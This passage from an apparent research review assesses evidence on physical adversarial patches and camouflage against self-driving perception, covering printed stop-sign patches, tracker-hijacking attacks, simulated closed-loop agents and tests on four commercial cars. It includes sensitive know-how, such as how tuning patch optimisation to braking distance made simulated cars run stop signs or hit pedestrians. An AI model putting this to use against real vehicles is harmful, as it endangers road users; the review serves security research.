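The comparison is limited evidence about rendering because the researchers optimised separate patches for the two tests, so the gap reflects differences in how they made the patches as well as how they tested them. The detectors are several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also never printed the patches behind these success rates. To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the patch's position and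 pixel values in the photographs with those in the digital versions. They did not check whether a detector made the same error on both images.

Their results also show that adding more kinds of random variation does not always help. Random colour changes and noise added during optimisation made little difference, perhaps because the photographs used to make the patches already contained real variation in light.

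### One fixed patch from many viewpoints

A patch with the right colours can still fail when the camera moves. Yuan and Zhang study this by reconstructing real scenes from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They optimise a patch for one view, called the anchor view, attach it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and render the scene from other viewpoints without changing the patch.

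To check the method, they printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each photograph of a printed patch, and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. They also tried the common shortcut of warping the flat patch and pasting it onto the image. They attacked a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, and used no driving software. The table gives the share of images in which the patch produced the intended wrong label.

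| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted flat patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
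| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Close up and at a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, while the digitally pasted version worked in 60% of images. Yuan and Zhang attribute the difference to the pasting shortcut, which leaves the patch looking too much as it does from the front.

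The paper reports that its method is 99.3% consistent with the physical tests, but this number compares the two overall averages and doesn't show that individual images gave the same result. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The paper acknowledges this weakness and bases its main conclusions on shorter distances. The effect of angle is also uneven. Beyond 45°, the printed patch succeeded in 0.2% of images at under 1 metre but in 66.9% at 1 to 3 metres. With only seven scenes, one or two objects may dominate some rows.

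Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views in each of 87 further scenes. Of these, 28 were scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data, which was filmed by cameras on vehicles. Success was generally highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. In the Waymo scenes the decline was steeper on one side, probably because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A vehicle's camera is rarely within 3 metres of such a sign, so this part of the study probably relies on the reconstruction at distances where the physical check was weakest.

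In the same renderings, patches optimised without expectation over transformation had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Strong variation during optimisation considerably widened the range of views in which patches succeeded, but even stronger variation brought no consistent further gain. Most of the improvement came from geometric changes, while variations in blur, noise, compression and resolution achieved almost nothing on their own.

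This result does not necessarily contradict the finding of Hingun and colleagues that lighting matters more than geometry, because the two studies varied different things. Yuan and Zhang changed the viewpoint but not the light, so preparing a patch for changes of viewpoint was bound to help most. They also found that the non-printability score made little difference, but they tested rendered patches, not printed ones. Their finding therefore shows only that restricting the colours does little to weaken the patch, not how much printable colours help when the patch is printed.

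### A sample of 5,400 simulated configurations

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) varied more conditions at once, entirely in simulation. The researchers optimised textures that cover much or all of an object's surface, so most of their attacks are closer to camouflage than to a patch. Their 10 objects, 5 camera paths, 9 weather and light conditions, 4 optimisation methods and 3 detectors can be combined in 5,400 ways. They ran 100 of these combinations, chosen so that each option appeared about equally often.

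In 14 of the 100 cases, the detector missed the object even without an attack, so these were excluded. The texture suppressed detection in 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%). Success depended heavily on the object. All 8 attacks on traffic lights succeeded, compared with 3 of 10 on stop signs and none of 10 on fire hydrants.

The camera path also had a statistically significant effect. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with a fixed, elevated camera, but only 20% of the time with a camera flying over the scene. Movement alone does not explain the difference, because attacks succeeded more often with a camera circling close to the object (65%) than with a fixed frontal camera (41%). None of the paths reproduces a car's approach along a road.

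Weather had no significant effect, but Phute and colleagues had optimised each texture for the weather it was tested in. A printed texture can't change with the weather, so they ran a second experiment with fixed textures on a simulated Audi. They scored the detector DETR by its average precision, where 1 means it finds the car reliably and 0 means it never does. With the elevated camera, their own texture reduced the score to 0 in all nine weather and light conditions.

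The control weakens this result. At dusk, at night and in moderate or heavy rain, a random texture also lowered the score to 0.10 or less, although the detector found the car in its ordinary paint every time. Little of the drop in those conditions can therefore be attributed to the optimisation. At noon in clear weather, the random texture had no effect, so the drop there was due to the optimised texture.

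With a moving camera, the optimised texture lost its advantage over the random one. It scored 0.78 on the flight over the car, 0.76 on the close circle and 0.95 on the wide one, while the random texture scored 0.64, 0.70 and 0.95. An earlier texture, RAUCA, did better than random on all three paths, scoring 0.49 to 0.59, but it did not hide the car reliably either. Phute and colleagues used no real light, ink or camera, so their experiment cannot show how much of a pattern survives printing and filming. It does show that a texture that works in every weather from one viewpoint can be no better than a random pattern from others.

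### Printed patches that kept their effect

Some researchers have printed patches and found that they still work, and Wang, He and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Their "appearing attack" uses a 2-by-4-metre poster that resembles the road surface and makes a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. In digital tests with the poster 7 to 10 metres from the car, the detector BEVDet reported a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre in 62.6% of attempts. It did so in 8.0% of attempts with a random pattern and 30.4% with a photograph of a real vehicle.

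For the physical test, the researchers built a platform with a front-facing colour camera and trained a detector for that camera and setting. They used a laser scanner on the platform only to label objects for training. They printed a poster on banner fabric and counted how often the detector detected a vehicle that wasn't there.

| Condition | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
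| Sunlight | 170 | 344 | 49.4% |
| Shade | 78 | 276 | 28.3% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 | 256 | 40.2% |
| Partly covered poster | 92 | 210 | 43.8% |
| Indoors | 57 | 292 | 19.5% |

In total, the poster succeeded in 500 of 1,378 attempts, or 36%. This is good evidence that a printed pattern can still work when it is creased, imperfectly coloured and recorded by a real camera. The drop in success from sunlight to shade agrees with Hingun and colleagues' finding about lighting, although the poster's designers had varied brightness and contrast during optimisation.

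If the attempts are successive frames of the same video, the success rates are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent attempts. The physical results include no plain or random poster as a control. Wang, He and colleagues report no digital success rate for the same custom detector, so readers cannot calculate how much printing reduced the effect. Their main paper gives neither the distance nor the number of sites for the printed test, and it does not report any vehicle driving itself or reacting to the phantom.

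*AdvReal* (2025) reports higher success rates for patterned clothing that hides its wearer from a detector. The method optimises the pattern using both flat images and three-dimensional models of people, and accounts for folds in the cloth and changes in lighting. In physical tests against the detector YOLOv12, its average success rate was 70.13%, compared with 21.65% and 19.70% for two earlier methods. At 4 metres, the average exceeded 90% both from the front and at an angle.

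These rates suggest that modelling cloth and light helps a great deal, as the formula for expectation over transformation would predict. But they measure how often a detector failed on images, not how a car behaved. *AdvReal* also counts a pedestrian as missed when the detector's confidence is below 0.5, so driving software that keeps detections at 0.3 or above would still register some of these people. During optimisation, the simulated camera was only 1 to 4 metres from the wearer.

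Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two detectors at once to make it work on others. They first printed whole images that already contained the patch and photographed them. This tests the effects of printing and the camera, but not the mismatch in lighting that matters in real scenes, because the patch and its surroundings are on the same sheet in the same light. They then placed printed patches in real outdoor and indoor scenes.

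Zhu and colleagues describe the physical success rates as high, but their evidence consists of example pictures, which show that the printed patch worked in some views. They don't report a success rate, camera model, distance or number of scenes, so the failure rate is unknown. The tests didn't involve a vehicle driving itself.

### The range of the physical tests

Most of the successful physical tests took place at short range. The rates above 90% for clothing apply at 4 metres, and the printed patches of Yuan and Zhang lost much of their effect beyond 3 metres. The simulated car in the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so a hiding attack on a sign has to work from further away than that.

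The pinhole formula gives a rough conversion between the two ranges. With the assumed focal length of 1,200 pixels, a patch 25.4 cm wide covers about 100 pixels at 3 metres. To cover as many at 15 metres, it would need to be 1.27 metres wide, which is wider than a 91-centimetre stop sign. The required width depends on the car, because a camera with a longer focal length records more pixels at the same distance. But a success rate measured from a few metres away can't be used as an estimate of the rate at braking distance unless the patch covers a similar number of pixels in both cases.

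An appearing attack is less constrained by range. A road poster that works only within 10 metres could still matter, because a phantom vehicle at that distance might trigger emergency braking.

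## From a missed detection to a wrong manoeuvre

The second premise in the argument from simulation to road is that the model's error changes what the vehicle does. For a stop-sign patch, the probability of this, P(M given C and E), depends mainly on how the tracker handles missed detections and how far from the stop line they happen. In some driving systems, it also depends on rules and controllers that can override the model.

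### How a tracker adds and deletes objects

Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a tracker needs several frames of evidence before it changes its list of objects. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker stores an estimated position and velocity for each object and uses them to predict where the object's box will be in the next frame. If a detected box overlaps the prediction closely enough, the tracker matches the two and corrects its estimate. It adds an object only after detecting it in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. To avoid losing an object the detector briefly misses, it deletes one only after R consecutive frames without a detection.

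The settings for H and R vary widely. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds of frames for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues lists H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that many production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

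Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the next n frames are all misses is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% for 6 frames, 1.5% for 40 and 0.2% for 60. With R = 60, a patch would need to hide the sign in 98.9% of frames to have even a 50% chance of getting it deleted within the next 60 frames. Jia and colleagues put the requirement at over 98%. The best road-test result they cite is a 72% success rate against a detector in a car driving at 30 km/h.

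These chances are for one particular run of frames, and a car's approach to a sign contains many such runs. A camera recording 20 frames a second captures about 45 frames while a car drives from 45 to 15 metres from a sign at 30 mph. A run of 6 misses somewhere in those 45 frames is almost certain, while a run of 40 still has only about a 2% chance.

The calculation also assumes that the tracker has already added the sign. If the patch works from the moment the sign comes into range, it only has to prevent H detections in a row. With a 90% miss rate and H = 4, the chance of four consecutive detections anywhere in the 45 frames is about 0.4%. A large R therefore protects well against losing a sign that the tracker has already added, but doesn't help the tracker add it.

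### Why successive frames are not independent

The cause of a missed detection, such as distance, glare or a poor viewing angle, usually persists into the next frame. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call detections at nearby moments "highly correlated". In one of their recorded drives, a laser-based detector lost a vehicle for three frames in a row, probably because the vehicle was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of three misses in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. A tracker built on that assumption would lower its estimated probability that the vehicle was still there from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for persistent misses, the estimate was still 87.5%.

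Correlation can change the outcome of an attack completely without changing its success rate per frame. Take three patches that all hide a sign in 90% of frames, and a tracker with R = 40:

- If the detector finds the sign in exactly every tenth frame, the longest run of misses is 9, and the tracker never deletes the sign.
- If the misses are independent, a given run of 40 frames has a 1.5% chance of deleting it.
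- If the patch hides the sign throughout the approach on nine days out of ten and never works on the tenth, it succeeds on 90% of approaches.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. Even when the detector rarely found the vehicle ahead, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. A researcher who publishes only the share of missed frames therefore leaves out the length of the gaps, which matters most for tracking.

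### Misses that come too late

A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop, not counting any delay in the software. Wang and colleagues use 6.0 m/s² as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 m/s² as a safe one. These values give the following distances.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 6.0 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
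| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If the tracker first adds a stop sign when the car is closer to the stop line than its minimum braking distance, the car will cross the line even with full braking. A patch that has hidden the sign up to that point can therefore stop working without changing the result. If the tracker is already tracking the sign at that distance, the planner can start braking in time, and later misses usually make no difference. They could matter only if the tracker deleted the sign during braking and the planner then released the brakes.

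The decisive stretch of road, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range, therefore runs from where the detector would first find a clean sign to the minimum braking distance. It can be short compared with the tracker's R. At 30 mph, a car covers 27 metres in 2 seconds. If the tracker keeps an object for 2 seconds, the misses must begin at least 42 metres from the stop line for the tracker to delete the sign before the last 15 metres.

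### Real stop signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign patches could make a car cross the stop line. They used three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and four detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. None of the original teams supplied source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks and used images shared by the third team. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original test conditions, close to the published 63.5%, so it probably reproduced the original attack well.

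They filmed their printed signs on sunny days, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine bands, most of them 5 metres long, and measured the detection rate in each band from at least 400 frames. The signs stood at the roadside, whereas in earlier experiments the camera had usually moved straight towards the sign.

The simulation applied these rates to the car's detections. If a patch had hidden the printed sign in 60% of frames in a band, the software randomly dropped 60% of the simulated car's detections in that band. Wang and colleagues ran each setting 10 times, from different starting positions, at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

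The patches hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and detector, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. For example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the minimum braking distance at 30 mph.

The frame-level rates also overstate the patches' effectiveness. They are averages over the nine bands, and every miss counts as a success, even in frames where the detector would have missed a clean sign too. YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, so in five of the nine bands the patch scored about 100% regardless of its design. Averaging the published results for clean signs in the same way gives the comparison below.

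| Detector and patch | Frames missed with patch | Frames missed with clean sign | Stop-line violations with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The patch with the highest rate, 71.2%, therefore added less than 5 percentage points to the detector's miss rate on the clean sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

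The absence of violations is informative only where the car also stopped for a clean sign. The paper's later comparisons omit YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because the car did not reliably stop in those settings even without a patch. With only ten runs per setting, zero violations in a setting is statistically compatible with a violation rate of up to about 31%, though a rate that high is unlikely overall because no setting had any violations.

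Braking strength matters more. At 35 mph, with a deceleration of 3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0, the original FTE patch caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the values of H and R. At the gentler deceleration, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 never detected the patched sign beyond 35 metres. The 0% result therefore depends on the car braking as hard as it can.

The simulation also discarded detections at random within each band, so it appears to have treated frames as independent. On a real road, both misses and detections would come in longer runs. Longer runs of misses make the tracker more likely to lose a sign, while longer runs of detections make the tracker more likely to register one, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. The error is probably small where the detection rate is close to 0% or 100%, as it was in many of the bands that decided the outcome.

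Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results hold for a real driving system on a road. Their study is good evidence that an attack that succeeds on individual frames does not necessarily succeed against the whole driving system, but its finding of no violations rests partly on simulation.

### How large the sign appears during an approach

The attacks failed partly because of how earlier researchers had prepared their patches for different distances. During expectation over transformation, they drew the sign's width in the image uniformly from a range, so 50 pixels was as likely as 250. Wang and colleagues show that a camera on an approaching car records a very different distribution of widths.

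By the pinhole formula, a sign of width L at distance D has an image width of s = f × L / D. The car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v, while its camera takes η frames per second. After F frames, the car has covered v × F / η metres, so

D = D₀ − v × F / η

Replacing D with f × L / s and solving for F gives

F(s) = (η / v) × (D₀ − f × L / s)

This is the number of frames the camera has taken by the time the sign has grown to width s. Its derivative is the number of frames per unit of width:

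dF/ds = η × f × L / (v × s²)

Everything on the right-hand side except s is constant, so the frequency of each size is proportional to 1/s². A faster car records fewer frames, but the distribution of sizes stays the same. Wang and colleagues confirmed the shape of this distribution in 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph.

With the focal length of 1,200 pixels used earlier and a 91-centimetre sign, an approach from 40 to 4 metres divides up as follows.

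| Distance | Sign width in pixels | Share of frames in a real approach | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 m | 27 to 55 | 56% | 11% |
| 20 to 10 m | 55 to 109 | 28% | 22% |
| 10 to 4 m | 109 to 273 | 17% | 67% |

Uniform sampling thus puts two thirds of the optimisation into the last 6 metres, which lie inside the minimum braking distance even at 25 mph. Only a ninth goes to distances beyond 20 metres, where the car would have to register the sign to stop from 35 mph. The derivation assumes constant speed, whereas a braking car records more frames at close range. This assumption is reasonable for the case the researchers wanted to model, because the car won't brake for the sign if a hiding attack works.

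### Patches designed with the vehicle in mind

Wang and colleagues then changed the optimisation to draw sign sizes from the 1/s² distribution and restricted those sizes to the system-critical range, which they calculated from the car's braking distance and the detector's reach. They printed and filmed the new signs as before and ran the same simulation. The table shows the results before and after both changes, leaving out the settings in which the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign.

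| Detector and patch | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, system-critical range | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | omitted | omitted |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | omitted |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

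Changing both the size distribution and the range raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 70%. Changing only the size distribution raised it by 20 percentage points, and changing only the range raised it by about 28, so the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The share of missed frames over all distances rose by only 17 to 21 points, and a higher share didn't always mean more violations. The original RP2 patch hid the sign in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE patch hid it from YOLOv5 in 62.3% and caused violations in every run at 35 mph. Violations depended on where the misses happened. At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned patch hid the sign in 93% to 100% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car needs only about 10 metres, and the same patch hid the sign in just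 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so the tracker registered it in time. The 10% violation rate at 25 mph comes from another version of the patch, with an added penalty for abrupt colour changes.

Changing the tracker settings did little to protect the simulated car. Wang and colleagues tested the redesigned FTE patch at 35 mph, at both decelerations, with the tracker set to keep objects for R = 5, 6 and 40 frames. The patch caused violations in about 98% of runs on average. Keeping objects for 40 frames worked no better than keeping them for 6, presumably because the patch hid the sign from far enough away that the tracker never added it.

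The earlier patches therefore failed partly because their design was flawed, so the original 0% result is not evidence that tracking and braking make cars safe from patches. But the redesigned patches have not been shown to work on a road either, because their high violation rates come from the same simulated car and the researchers had full access to the detectors they attacked.

The original 0% also applies only to stop signs. When Wang and colleagues simulated an earlier T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs without the redesign. The redesign raised the rate to 82%. They inserted the pattern digitally into real videos instead of printing it, so the comparison with the printed stop signs is not exact.

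### Attacks on the tracker itself

An attacker can also use a patch to exploit the tracker's error correction. Jia and colleagues describe an attack in which the patch shifts an object's detected box slightly to one side instead of just removing it. The tracker matches the shifted box to the object and infers that the object is moving that way. When the detector works normally again, the stored track may have drifted too far for the tracker to match it to the real object. The false track then persists for up to R frames, while the tracker takes H frames to add the real object again.

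With R = 60 and H = 6 at 30 frames a second, a parked car could appear to move into the lane for 2 seconds, or a car ahead could vanish from the tracker's list for 0.2 seconds. A large R protects against simple hiding attacks but makes the first error last longer.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from recorded drives. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three, whereas attacks that only suppressed detection succeeded in at most 25% of cases. A tracker therefore does not always filter out short errors, but the test is weak evidence about printed patches because the software computed a suitable pattern for individual frames and no vehicle responded to the false tracks. A fixed print would have to produce the right shift in the right frames as the view changed.

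*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) also argues for judging attacks by their effect on tracking, because altered images can break one object's track into fragments or create tracks for objects that don't exist. But a broken track is still a component-level result until researchers test how the planner responds to it.

### Complete driving agents in a closed loop

The stop-sign study replaced the detector's output with measured rates, so its simulation did not use the car's camera images. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) instead placed patches in the simulated scene and let complete driving programs, called agents, respond to them. The agents were entries in the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition for software that drives in the CARLA simulator. Each agent turns camera images and other inputs into steering, throttle and brake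 commands. Wong and colleagues did not write the agents, so they could not have built a target that happened to suit the attack.

The study used three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. In TCP and NEAT, a neural network predicts waypoints, the positions through which the car should drive, and a PID controller, a simple feedback mechanism, turns them into commands. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, both agents steer towards the target instead. Rails predicts commands directly and does not use GPS targets.

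The first type of patch was meant to stop the car on an open, straight road. It worked on all three agents, and no car completed its route. Wong and colleagues repeated the test three times with TCP and got the same result. Neither a patch of random noise nor one optimised without allowing for colour and lighting stopped the car, so the effect came from the specific pattern and not just from an unusual object on the road.

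The second type of patch was meant to steer the car into the opposite lane on a straight road, or to make it miss a right turn. Wong and colleagues report that none of these patches made a car driven by TCP or NEAT leave its lane. The patches still misled the networks. On the straight road, for example, TCP's predicted waypoints pointed left, but the agent did not steer left.

The researchers switched off the GPS rules to find out which module had compensated for the error. TCP then followed the false waypoints and left its lane, which is strong evidence that its GPS rule had protected it. NEAT still took the right turn, and Wong and colleagues suggest that its PID controller was responsible.

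In a further test, the researchers used no patch and instead set the direction computed from the waypoints to a constant value, much as the Camry test replaced the lane detector's output. Both cars stayed in their lanes with the GPS rules on and left them with the rules off. NEAT's controller therefore does pass on a large, lasting error, so the error from the patch was probably too small or too brief.

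| Agent | Patch meant to stop the car | Patch meant to change its direction | What absorbed the steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Car stayed in its lane | GPS rule |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Car stayed in its lane | GPS rule, and probably the PID controller |
| Rails | Car stopped | No result reported | Unknown |

The same agent can thus be vulnerable to one manoeuvre and protected against another. The GPS rule only compares the car's direction with its route, which may be why it did not prevent the false stops. Wong and colleagues calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Rails has no such rule, so a steering test on it would have been a useful comparison.

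In these case studies, the researchers tested the stopping patches on only one road, and the steering patches on that road and one turn. They optimised each patch on images from the place where they tested it. They also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because daylight bleached the colours, so the successful stops are weak evidence that a printed patch would work in sunlight. Satellite positioning can also be less reliable outside a simulator, so a GPS rule might protect a real car less well.

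Results from one location can change considerably over a larger sample. The patch in *Off the Rails* that succeeded against all four planners on a single driving log had much less effect on one of them, GTRS-Dense, across many logs. The planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3% and its collision rate rose by at most 3.7%. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding one pattern that works in many scenes, not to general robustness of the planner, which did badly when the researchers altered its images digitally.

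### An agent with a safety controller

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compared two more agents in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine camera images with data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Transfuser's network predicts waypoints, which a controller turns into commands. Interfuser's network also predicts where other objects are and which traffic rules apply, and a safety controller uses these predictions to limit the commands.

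The researchers altered the camera images to imitate three attacks, none of which used patches: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint digital patterns that make detectors find objects that aren't there. They left the lidar data intact. The experiment is still relevant to patches because it shows how complete agents react when their camera data is wrong.

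Both agents drove the same 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations. Some of the results follow.

| Attack on the camera images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
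| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects in every frame, stronger setting | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Severe interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Severe interference in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Both agents failed under continuous blur, even though their lidar data was intact. In most other settings, Interfuser's score fell less than Transfuser's, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to the safety controller. When they blurred every 11th frame, or about two frames a second, Transfuser had two collisions and Interfuser ran one red light. Transfuser has no separate tracker to compensate for a bad frame, and its collisions under such brief disturbances suggest that the calculation based on consecutive misses does not apply to every end-to-end agent.

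The evidence for the safety controller is weaker than the evidence for TCP's GPS rule. The two agents differ in other ways, and Sahu and colleagues did not run Interfuser with the controller switched off. They report one result per setting on a single route, and some results are erratic. Transfuser drove perfectly with severe interference in every 4th frame, but scored only 21.6 with the same interference in every 11th. Small differences in timing can change the surrounding traffic in a closed-loop simulation, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

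The safety controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously, with unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route even without an attack.

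## From research models to commercial cars

The third premise in the argument from simulation to road is that the target car's model resembles the one on which researchers optimised the patch. This premise corresponds to P(E given C) in the product of probabilities, the chance that the car's model errs on what its camera has recorded. Researchers usually cannot access that model, so the premise depends on how well a patch optimised on a surrogate model transfers to it.

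### Surrogate models and transfer

Researchers use the target model's weights in a white-box attack, but in a black-box attack they know neither the weights nor the design. Papers use different names for attacks in which researchers optimise a patch on a surrogate model and then try it on an unknown one. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patches on traffic signs, calls these attacks "gray-box", while *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calls them black-box.

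Attacks can transfer because models trained on similar photographs for similar tasks tend to rely on similar visual features. A pattern can mislead both models if it exploits a feature they share, but not if it exploits a quirk of the surrogate. Researchers can favour shared features by optimising on several models at once. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) did this for camouflage in the CARLA simulator, then tested the result on a 1:18 scale model car using printed film. The camouflage succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the group of research models, which was lower than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and the physical test sites.

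An attacker can also work without a surrogate by sending the target model thousands of slightly different images and keeping the changes that move its output in the desired direction. This works for a model that anyone can download or query online. It is impractical for a model inside a car, because the car shows the driver at most a sign symbol and the attacker would have to print a new patch for every query.

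### What differs in a production car

Researchers commonly train detectors on public photo collections. A manufacturer can train on footage from its own cameras, choose a stricter detection threshold to avoid false alarms, and use an older or smaller network that suits the car's computer. Each difference could make a patch more or less effective, and outsiders can't tell which without testing the car.

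Other sources of information may also contradict the camera. Radar can show that a phantom vehicle has no solid body, but it can't read a stop sign. A map of sign positions could supply a sign that the camera missed. The car also has rules, called product logic, for handling detections, such as when to display a speed limit and how long to keep it.

The camera may be the only source of traffic sign information in many cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* looked at the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that at least 13 offered camera-based sign recognition. For 12 of those 13, the websites and manuals mentioned no source other than the camera. This is weak evidence, since manuals don't necessarily describe everything the software does.

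### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

The same study contains the broadest test of premise 3 discussed here. The team that simulated approaches to stop signs wrote it with one new member. They list only two earlier tests of printed sign attacks on commercial cars, each limited to one car model and one attempt per attack.

The team borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which of the five they left out or which result belongs to which car, under an agreement with the manufacturers. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

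They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only published hiding attacks whose physical patches had transferred between models. As in their stop-sign study, they had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt all three. Under the original conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within 3 percentage points of the published success rates, and their SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original. They optimised each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then ran all 30 combinations of five functions, three attacks and two surrogates three times each.

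The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and drove past it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign, or as it passes a speed limit sign, because the new limit applies from there. All five functions recognised the clean signs in every run.

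| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Surrogate | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| RP2 | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

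Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two always did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The transfer rates in the original papers average 51.6%. The measure, which the team calls "system-level", covers only the sign recognition system. A person drove the car, so the tests don't show whether any vehicle would have failed to stop automatically.

### Poor transfer and one weak function

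These attacks generalised poorly. The two patches that always hid the stop sign from Car 2 never hid it from Car 1, and the same methods failed on Car 2's speed limit function. Published transfer rates didn't predict the outcome. FTE had the highest rate and was reported in its original paper to work against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all 30 runs here.

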